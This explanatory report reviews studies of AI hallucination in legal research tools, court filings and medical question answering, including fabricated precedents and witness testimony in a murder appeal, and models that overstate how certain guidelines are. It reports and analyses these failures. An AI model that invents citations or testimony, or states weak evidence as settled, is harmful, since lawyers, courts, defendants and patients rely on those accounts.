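The figure for Ask Practical Law AI makes the tool look more reliable than it was, because it declined to answer, missed the point or gave no source on 62% of the questions. It gave complete, correct answers to only 19%, so close to half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and with proper support, and Westlaw's tool did so for about 42%.

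Hallucination rates were high on general legal questions and only slightly higher on questions that depended on the jurisdiction or date. The tools did best on questions with a false premise. These comparisons are rough because each group contains few questions. For example, if a tool hallucinates on a third of 30 factual questions, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

Rates per answer are also hard to compare, because the name of a judge is a single claim, whereas an explanation of a doctrine contains many. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and the team thinks this partly explains Westlaw's higher rate. General questions could therefore have high rates even if each statement of doctrine were more reliable than each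 statement about a case. Still, someone who relies on the whole answer is exposed to every error in it.

Some of the errors concerned textbook rules. In US federal courts, a dying person's statement about the cause of death can be used as evidence in a homicide prosecution or a civil case. Ask Practical Law AI wrongly replied that the rule could in theory apply to any case. The question is settled and general, and much has been written about it.

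The team compared the answers with the documents the tools had retrieved to find what caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and documents that did not apply to the question contributed to 38%. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. These percentages can overlap because a hallucination can have several causes. In one answer, Westlaw's tool said that a court had recognized players' rights to things they created in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner. Errors like this have little to do with how rare a fact is in the training data, because a model can confuse a party's position with the court's even when it has the right document.

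### An abortion standard that no longer applied

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states could not place an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. In June 2022 it overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Courts now apply a much more lenient test, rational basis review, under which a law survives if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim. People agree that federal courts must apply this test, even though they disagree bitterly about whether *Dobbs* was right.

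Almost two years later, Lexis+ AI still answered that the undue burden standard applied. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned and that describes the *Casey* standard. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and was still good law would have missed the error. To catch it, she would have had to notice that the passage relied on *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled.

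Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, even though its own sources contained the correct law. All three articles it cited discussed the end of *Casey*, and one had "Overturning of Roe" in its title.

Older documents probably outnumber newer ones here. Judges, scholars and journalists described the undue burden standard as current law for thirty years, and a search for similar wording will still find many of those documents. The researchers also suggest that when a widely stated rule conflicts with a retrieved document, a model may repeat what it learned in training. This could explain the second tool's answer, but nobody outside the company can check.

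The monofact bound does not cover this case, because *Casey* is among the most often repeated cases in law. Repetition helps a model state a general principle correctly only while the principle remains true. After a court overrules it, the same repetition makes the model more likely to give the old answer. The standard was outdated rather than invented, but the study counted these answers as hallucinations because the tools presented it as current law with citations that didn't support it.

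Retrieval is a better remedy when the new rule is missing from the model's training data. On an administrative law exam described in LLRX, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A search could have found that decision, whereas with *Casey*, both tools already had access to newer law.

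The correct answer can also change after a test. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people in the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) could lose the right to buy a gun if they were under a domestic violence restraining order. The graders marked this as a hallucination because, according to the cited article, the Fifth Circuit had struck down the relevant federal ban. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, soon after the test, so nearly the same answer would now be correct.

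*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a plausible legal claim with a real citation should be graded as reliable only if the source has authority in the relevant place, on the relevant date and for that exact proposition. A legal question can thus have a settled answer that later changes. Outdated answers are harder to detect because a reader who learned the old rule in law school will recognize it and see no reason to check.

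A tool's design can make errors even harder to detect. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The team suspects that the tool wrote the text first and then removed citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations left readers without sources for the claims they most needed to check.

### Tenancy law in three cities

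The law also varies from place to place. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, rewrote them as short scenarios without place names, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer, cite a specific provision and summarize it. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the actual provisions. Each city has 300 answers:

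| | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The first column includes harmless errors. For example, a model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that doesn't exist. Major hallucinations, in which the summary got something essential wrong, are a better guide to harm. They were nearly twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

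Housing law had the highest overall rate, 65% across the three cities, and employment law the lowest, 44%. In Sydney, the models cited the Fair Work Act, which covers employment throughout Australia, 33 times and hallucinated in 39% of those answers. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only New South Wales, 32 times, and none of those answers was fully accurate.

Curran and colleagues suggest that people write more about the laws of larger jurisdictions, so models learn them better. The two Australian statutes fit this explanation. London fits it less well, because the models did worse on English law than on Californian law even though English law applies to more people. Another possible reason for that difference is that California gathers much of its law into a few large codes. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London. The study was not designed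 to separate these explanations and can't do so.

Most tenancy rules are both settled and general, since one provision binds every landlord in the state. The results suggest that a model can still be unreliable on such rules when they cover a small place, so a question isn't safe just because it concerns a general principle. Test results from one country may therefore be a poor guide to a model's accuracy in another.

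Tenants are also unlikely to catch the errors. Lou and Shin (2026) note in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases in 2013 had no lawyer. They argue that legal benchmarks overstate how well models serve such people, because lawyers have already selected and ordered the relevant facts in the test questions. A frightened tenant may leave out the fact that decides the case, or base the question on a popular myth about the law. In the Sydney scenarios, the researchers had likewise condensed each Reddit post into a few neutral sentences, so real tenants might have received worse answers.

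The team asked the models each question ten times and found that they hallucinated much less often when the answers were identical (the correlation was −0.89). An app could therefore warn users of possible hallucinations when its answers vary. But this would not catch an error that a model makes every time, and models are likely to keep repeating a rule that was standard for thirty years but no longer applies.

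### What has improved since 2024

Models now invent far fewer cases than they did in 2023, but progress has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false, meaning the case did not exist or the name and reference did not match. The rate fell to 1.2% with GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was back up to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

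Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. This makes checking harder, but it doesn't explain the recent rise in false citations, since GPT-4o chose the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate. The study did not count real cases cited for something they don't support.

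Figures like these depend on the database used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked identical text against two versions of the same national registry, built ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate was 15% to 21% with one version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the other, and the ranking of the four systems changed. Most of the citations counted as invented were real but missing from the registry. Liu and colleagues used Westlaw as well as a free database, which should limit this problem for US cases, but the problem could be serious for lower courts and small countries.

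The main later test of research tools is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 the company put 200 questions written by US law firms to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than all four. The specialist tools scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

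The graders gave each answer between 0 and 3 points, so these scores are not hallucination rates. LLRX infers from them that about one answer in five contains errors, but an average of 80% could mean that four answers in five were perfect and the fifth worthless, or that 40% were perfect and the other 60% had minor errors. The results also can't show whether the tools from 2024 have improved, because none of them took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI.

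Specificity alone did not explain which questions caused trouble. Every product did well when asked for two new thresholds in a federal rule on commodities trading. The thresholds were recent and very specific, but the question named the rule to look up. The tools did much worse when asked whether California law gives special remedies to someone who buys from a "sponsor" through an unlicensed broker. This was a securities question, but some of the tools treated it as a real estate question. The lawyers understood it and got full marks. With retrieval, the hard part may be working out which law applies.

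Scores were also 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not drop. Fourteen questions are too few to say much about any one product, but the result is in the same direction as the small difference in *Hallucination-Free?* and the large one between Los Angeles and Sydney.

The best recent evidence that particular facts are riskier comes from Japan. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), annotators checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their essays. They labeled 67% of mentions of precedents as hallucinations, compared with 15% of mentions of laws. This is roughly what one would expect if general rules were safer, since a precedent is one court's decision and a law covers everyone. However, some of the prompts seem to have supplied relevant laws, which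 would have made those easier to cite correctly. The models were also old, and the newest, o3, hallucinated more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus.

None of these studies repeats the 2024 comparison of question types with current tools. Several kinds of test have found that AI does better on famous cases and large jurisdictions. There is much less evidence that doctrine is in itself safer than case details, and outdated doctrine is a clear exception.

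Small current models also still tend to answer when they should abstain. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from court opinions that each cite a case, and asked them to choose that case's holding from five options. The best model chose correctly 88% of the time. In a second version, Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, and the much older GPT-4o-mini had the highest. These are cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest ones may do better.

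Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of those items. But it rejected the right holding in 26% of the items that had one, while the general-purpose models did so in fewer than 8%. Accepting an answer only when two models of different kinds agreed cut wrong citations by about half but left more work for a human reviewer. Demir argues that this can be worthwhile, since an unnecessary abstention means one more search for a lawyer, while a wrong holding may end up in a court filing.

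## Court filings: invented precedents, invented testimony and misdescribed cases

Opponents and judges read court filings, so they catch some of the AI fabrications in them. A brief may cite a precedent that does not exist, misdescribe a real one, or misstate the facts of the dispute, such as what a witness said at trial.

Whether a case exists, what the court wrote in it and what a witness said under oath are all settled, specific questions. Fabricated answers to them still differ greatly in how much harm they do, partly because some are much easier to catch, so harm depends on more than how settled and specific the question is. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out that a case doesn't exist. Catching a false account of a real case requires reading the case, and catching invented testimony requires the trial record, which few people outside the dispute ever see.

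### Precedents that do not exist

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents that would stop the court from dismissing the claim. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that their brief cited at least six cases that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

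*Mata* made the problem famous, though Charlotin lists four earlier cases from Brazil, Australia, England and Maine. It also shows why invented precedents are relatively easy to catch. Looking up a case name takes a minute and requires no knowledge of aviation law. If a reasonably complete database has no such case, the lawyer who cited it can hardly defend the citation.

Courts can also limit the damage once they discover a fabrication. In *Williamson v. Meyers*, decided in Delaware in May 2026, a federal court found one non-existent authority in the plaintiff's papers, told the plaintiff, and disregarded the arguments that relied on it. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in the same state fined two lawyers $3,000 after the court found invented authorities in a brief from the year before, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A third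 lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute, was not fined.

In cases like these, much of the harm is the time other people lose. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges complain fake citations distract them from the merits. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that declined to punish a creditor's lawyer for false citations and quotations. One judge dissented, partly because the errors had made the court's work harder.

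This protection works only if somebody checks the filing. Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to do so, but they may be using AI too. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed the lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it. If neither side checks its own citations, they probably won't check each other's carefully either, so the judge has to do it.

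### Real cases, false accounts

In 2026, a lawyer in Delaware corrected a brief that contained AI fabrications, but he removed only the easily detected ones. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) describes the case, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute in the state's Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees. The plaintiffs filed the brief on January 22. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version.

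The correction deleted the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the new brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest, nearly always have financial stakes aligned with those of the organizations they serve. *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

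Deleting the quotation marks made the fabrication harder to catch. Anyone can search an opinion for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it isn't there. A paraphrase may be fair even if none of its words appear in the opinion, so a reader has to read the case to judge it, and the lawyer can argue that it is accurate. When the defendants listed the remaining errors, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the matter with him before going to the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

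The false claim about *Perconti* also shows that a fabrication can be both specific and general. It misstates what one case held, but the brief used it to support a general principle about how Delaware courts see fiduciaries. That principle sounds reasonable enough that a busy reader might accept it without opening the case.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. On November 13 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. His clients had already won the fee dispute in February, so the fabrication did them no obvious harm. But their opponents had to read the cited cases, write to the court, and repeat some of that work after the correction.

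Other lawyers have tried similar repairs. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a lawyer in Oregon deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported, and the court called this a coverup. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that analyzed Charlotin's database, the $110,204 award in that case is the largest against a US lawyer in the data. Such awards can include the other side's legal fees. In another case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to fix them and filed the new version, which also contained fabrications, without reading it. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of his motion.

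The false accounts in *Leiske* were discovered because the defendants could pay lawyers to read every cited case. Few tenants who face eviction without a lawyer could have done the same. They might discover that a case cited against them doesn't exist, but they would find it much harder to show that a real case had been misdescribed.

### Testimony that nobody gave

The most serious recent example comes from New Mexico, where Oscar Renee Sandoval was serving a life sentence after a jury convicted him of murdering his wife. Stephen Aarons, a defense lawyer with more than 40 years of experience, took over his appeal to the state's Supreme Court. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that Aarons told the justices he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary".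 He used the output in his main brief.

The court described the result in an order of September 9, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which gives a detailed account of the order, Aarons admitted that the brief contained:

- testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, Officer Michelle Amarillo, Officer Sanchez, Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez
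- false testimony from Danny Stanton that Sandoval had threatened him, and from Linda Stanton about threats to her husband
- false testimony from Mariah Chavez, and from the invented Marquez, about the shooter's clothes and appearance
- false accounts of two real decisions of the same court, *State v. Lopez* and *State v. Manus*.

Sources differ on whether the Stantons exist. *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (Cole, 2026) describes them as made up. But the court listed them and Chavez separately from the fabricated witnesses, as people to whom the brief attributed false testimony. *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper 'Supervision' of Generative AI Output* (Internet for Lawyers) also reports that at least one of the misquoted people did testify at the trial.

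The theorem about rare facts does not explain these inventions, because Aarons had supplied a transcript, so ChatGPT did not have to recall the trial from its training data. Perhaps the transcript was too long for ChatGPT to use reliably.

Some of the errors were much easier to catch than others. A search of the transcript for "Amarillo" would have shown that no such officer testified. Searching for a name would not expose testimony falsely attributed to a witness who did appear. For that, a reader would have to compare the brief with what the witness said. Invented precedents are likewise easier to catch than misdescribed ones.

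Aarons was best placed to check, since he had the transcript. *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026) reports that he told the court he had not compared it with the summary. The prosecution's lawyers and the justices could also consult the trial record, and Internet for Lawyers credits the court with the discovery. Sandoval could probably have recognized that some of the witnesses had never appeared, if somebody had shown him the brief. But Aarons admitted that he had not told his client about the false statements or the proceedings that followed. He had told only Sandoval's family, and only that there was a problem with a brief. A journalist or law professor reading the brief could have looked up *Lopez* and *Manus*, but could not easily have found out who testified at a trial in Las Cruces.

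Sandoval had a lot to lose. Appeals courts work from the trial record and do not hear the witnesses again. They often have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough, or whether a mistake at the trial could have changed the verdict. Sandoval's own lawyer told the court that his client had threatened a man and that witnesses had described the shooter. If the justices had believed this, they might have thought the case against Sandoval was stronger than it was. They would also have had little reason to doubt it, because defense lawyers do not usually invent evidence against their clients.

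The court noticed the problem, but correcting it took time. It struck all the briefs in the appeal, appointed the public defender's office to represent Sandoval, and said that new briefing would follow, with a hearing expected in its 2026–2027 term. A docket list from the New Mexico Supreme Court (2025) shows that the appeal opened on April 3, 2025. Seventeen months later, the written arguments had to start again. Preparing an appeal is slow anyway, so not all of that time was wasted, but Sandoval will spend any further delay in prison.

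The court held Aarons in contempt and referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board. It barred him from appearing before the justices until any disciplinary case is over and ordered him to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The justices found that he had shown little remorse or concern for Sandoval. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake.

Castel's fine in *Mata* was also $5,000, although that client was seeking damages and Sandoval was trying to overturn a life sentence. Fines are therefore a poor measure of harm. Courts base them partly on how the lawyer behaves afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, for example, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming, as Vaquill AI notes.

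### Charlotin's database and what it misses

On October 10, 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,184 decisions worldwide, up from about 712 at the end of 2025. Of the 2,184, 1,492 came from the United States. Vaquill AI attributed 885 of the US entries to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers.

Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation. Many of the courts only issued a warning, and Vaquill AI found a professional sanction marked in 116 of the 587 entries for US lawyers.

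He sorts the problems into categories that include fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresentation. He also notes whether each one concerns case law, another legal rule, or exhibits and submissions. The 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's list at the end of May 2026 cover about ten days, and 48 of them have a category. Counting them gives these totals:

| Problem | Entries with this problem | Entries with only this problem |
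|---|---|---|
| Invented case or legal rule | 40 | 10 |
| Misrepresented case or legal rule | 28 | 1 |
| False quotation from a case | 14 | 4 |
| Invented exhibit or submission | 1 | 1 |
| Other invention | 1 | 1 |

Misrepresentation is common in these entries, but in 26 of the 28 entries with a misrepresented case or rule, the filing also contained an invented one. The data fit two explanations. People who don't check whether a case exists may not check what it says either. Or judges may start reading the real cases closely only after they have found a fake one, in which case a brief that misdescribes real cases but invents none will often escape notice.

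Either way, the table doesn't reliably show how often each problem occurs. Suppose 1,000 briefs contain an invented case, and another 1,000 misdescribe a real one. If courts catch half of the invented cases and one in twenty of the misdescriptions, the database will contain 500 invented cases and 50 misdescriptions. Invented cases will make up 91% of the entries, even though both problems are equally common. False facts about the dispute may be even more underrepresented, because only a few people have the documents needed to catch them. So the single entry for exhibits and submissions, the category closest to the New Mexico testimony, doesn't show that such fabrications are rare.

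The database cannot give a hallucination rate either, because that would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI and how many of those contained fabrications that nobody noticed. The growth in entries doesn't necessarily mean that models are fabricating more often. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 37 US entries for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for the first seven months of 2026, and calls the data a "rapid acceleration of errors". But the 2024 and 2025 models that Liu and colleagues tested invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 had. More people may be using AI for legal work, and judges who have heard of *Mata* may be quicker to check.

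The entries are better evidence that particular failures happen. For instance, they show that lawyers who avoid chatbots are still at risk. Vaquill AI found 30 to 40 entries for US lawyers that named a product sold for legal work, the kind of tool that *Hallucination-Free?* tested.

### Fabrications in rulings

Fabrications can also get past the judge. Langham counts four US entries in 2025 in which a judge was responsible for the hallucinated material, and four more by late July 2026. Charlotin's entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, decided in May 2026, attributes a fabricated case and a misrepresented legal rule to both a lawyer and a judge. A California appeals court reversed the judgment and sent the case back. The entry does not give the reason for the reversal, so the fabrication may not have decided the appeal.

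The selection effect is probably stronger for rulings than for briefs. An opponent has good reason to look for mistakes in a brief before the judge decides. After the decision, the winner has no reason to look, and the loser may not be able to afford an appeal. Meanwhile, officials can enforce the order. If the ruling is published, other lawyers may cite it, and anyone who looks it up will find that it exists.

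Cole reports that court reporters have submitted transcripts with AI-generated errors, so the trial record can be wrong too. The four invented witnesses in Sandoval's appeal were detectable because the official record did not mention them. If a false statement gets into the transcript itself, comparing a brief that repeats it with the transcript will not reveal the error.

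## Medical advice where the evidence is strong and where it is weak

Doctors, unlike lawyers, have an agreed scale for how settled a question is. The specialist panels that write clinical guidelines grade their recommendations by the strength of the evidence, so researchers can compare a model's answers on well-supported advice with its answers on advice that rests on a few small studies. Most recommendations are general principles that cover a whole class of patients, so the comparison varies how settled a question is while keeping it about equally general. It does not test whether a model invents details in one patient's record, which is a different problem.

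### How guidelines grade their advice

The panel that writes a guideline usually gives each recommendation two grades. The quality of the evidence, also called its certainty, is how sure the panel is about what the treatment does. The strength of the recommendation is how firmly the panel advises it.

Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE. Randomized trials start as high-certainty evidence, which a panel can mark down for problems such as bias (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). Panels make a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, and a weak or "conditional" one when the balance is less clear (D'Souza, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*).

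The American Heart Association (AHA) has its own labels for the strength of a recommendation and the evidence behind it. Class 1 recommendations are strong, 2a moderate and 2b weak, while class 3 covers treatments that bring no benefit or do harm. Evidence levels run from A, which usually means several randomized trials, to C, which means limited data or only expert opinion.

The strength of a recommendation often doesn't match the quality of the evidence behind it. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) used 59 graded statements from four European guidelines on colorectal disease. Its counts imply that 10 of the 44 strong recommendations rested on low-quality evidence, while 7 of the 15 weak ones had evidence of high or moderate quality. A panel may know very well what an operation does and still recommend it only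 weakly because the benefit barely outweighs the burden. So a weak recommendation can mean that the options are nearly equal, or that nobody knows which is better.

Neither grade measures disagreement directly, since specialists may all agree that the evidence is poor. Still, a class 1 recommendation with level A evidence is about as settled as medicine gets, while a class 2b recommendation based on expert opinion is far from settled.

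### Agreement with heart guidelines

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the evidence supported each of 2,581 American Heart Association recommendations issued between 2020 and 2025. The model could answer yes, no or unknown, and it matched the reference answer 94.0% of the time.

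Most of the 158 errors concerned recommendations with weak evidence. Limited data supported the recommendations in 81 cases and expert opinion in 20, compared with 3 for level A evidence. When grouped by strength of recommendation, 115 of the errors concerned class 2b. These are raw counts, so the pattern could partly reflect how many recommendations are in each group. But limited-data recommendations would have to be 27 times as common as level A ones to explain the difference between 81 errors and 3.

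However, most of the errors were not fabrications. In the version published in March 2026, Wang and Chen (2026) report that GPT-4o-mini answered "unknown" in 132 of the 158 cases and "no" in the other 26. "Unknown" is a form of abstention and may be reasonable when the recommendation is weak. One guideline called the effectiveness of tranexamic acid for a type of brain hemorrhage "not well established". The model answered "no", and the study marked this wrong because the reference answer was "yes".

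Nearly all the reference answers seem to have been "yes". If so, a program that always said "yes" would have scored at least as well as GPT-4o-mini. The test measures agreement with a guideline, not how often a model invents medical claims, and nobody judged what would happen to a patient who followed the wrong answers. A better design would score agreement and harm separately. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, two senior specialists rated whether each recommendation matched the hospital team's decision and whether it was safe, potentially risky or harmful.

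Another part of Wang and Chen's study says more about fabrication. They used 8,530 questions drawn from Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a treatment, and this time the correct answer could be "no evidence". The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer:

| Correct answer | Questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 78% | 75% |
| No | 2,309 | 40% | 65% |
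| No evidence | 1,054 | 17% | 37% |

GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to 622 (59%) of the "no evidence" questions. For example, it said that drugs ease anxiety in people with chronic lung disease, although the review had found too little evidence to tell. Such an answer claims an unproven benefit, which is much closer to fabrication than answering "unknown".

The reference answers are not perfect either. GPT-4o wrote them from the abstracts, and human reviewers agreed with 85% of those they checked. Much of the variation between reviewers came from how one reviewer distinguished "no" from "no evidence". But noise of that size would not easily explain why GPT-5 was half as accurate on "no evidence" questions as on "yes" questions.

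### Correct advice, stated too firmly

A model can recommend the right treatment and still mislead a patient about how sure doctors are. In December 2025, Maida and colleagues wrote a short case for each of their 59 statements and asked GPT-5.2 what to do. Three specialists judged whether the answer matched the guideline and whether its wording suited the grades:

| | Content matched | Wording suited the grades |
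|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendations | 40 of 44 (91%) | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Weak recommendations | 14 of 15 (93%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The typical error was telling the doctor she "should" or "must" do something the panel had only suggested. Maida and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the advice is in the guideline. But the stronger wording misstates how settled the question is, as when a lawyer wrongly claims in a brief that most courts agree. Anyone with the guideline can look up the recommendation's grade, so the error can be checked even when the best treatment is in dispute.

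The mismatch between the model's wording and the grades is also fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers told the model to consider the grades and adjust its wording, the wording suited the grades in 56 of 59 answers, up from 44. The sample was small, and the specialists knew each statement's grade when they judged the wording. Patients are also unlikely to know to ask for the grades.

Smaller models may not know how strong the evidence for a clinical claim is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence for clinical claims, and they did no better than chance. A simple statistical tool could partly recover the grades from the models' internal activity, though mostly by picking up on how the claims were worded.

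### When the experts disagree

At the regular St. Gallen conference, a panel of breast cancer specialists votes on treatment questions that trials have not resolved, which gives a direct measure of how much they disagree. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026), in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, put 81 questions from the 2025 meeting to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models chose the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time. Their agreement with the panel was below 50% where the panel was badly split and 75% to 100% where it was nearly unanimous. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* found a similar gap with three older models.

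A model that disagrees with a divided panel isn't necessarily wrong, since many panelists also disagreed with the most popular answer. An oncologist on the team reviewed the 40 questions on which at most two of the four models matched the panel. He attributed 18 to gaps in knowledge or poor reasoning. In 14 the models had made a defensible choice, and in 8 they had raised a point that fit the evidence but that the panel had given little weight. So in one specialist's opinion, more than half were not clear mistakes. A benchmark that counted all 40 as errors would greatly exaggerate how badly models do on contested questions.

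Models sometimes hedge too much instead of sounding too sure. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, sets of research abstracts that sometimes contradicted each other. On real conflicts, the models reached the reviewers' preferred conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. In 69% of the failures that the team analyzed, the models refused to commit to a main conclusion. However, the questions were about biology and drugs, and the models were told to pick a side. A patient asking for advice might be better off with the hedged answer.

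### Confidence when information conflicts or is missing

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings that some clinical details might be missing. Average confidence barely changed, falling from 81% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o. The researchers see this as a failure to account for uncertainty. But they hadn't removed any details, and the models' accuracy hardly changed either, so their steady confidence may have been justified.

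Their second experiment is more convincing. They replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". GPT-4o abstained by choosing this option only 38% of the time, and GPT-5 only 19%. However, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on only 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. A test that counted only abstentions would not show this difference.

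Conflicting documents can change a model's answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) asked six small open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, with and without web pages to read. Average accuracy was 82% with no page, 92% with a correct page and 43% with an incorrect one. With both pages, it was 83% when the correct page came first and 71% when it came second. Reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points with only the correct page and 46 with only the incorrect one.

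Overall figures can hide this kind of failure. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) tested the small model GPT-4.1-nano on 45 invented cases, each in three versions, asking whether the patient had Alzheimer's-type decline or depression. On cases with a right answer, the model was 94% accurate, and its confidence generally fell when information was missing. But when moderate signs of Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, and its confidence averaged 73%.

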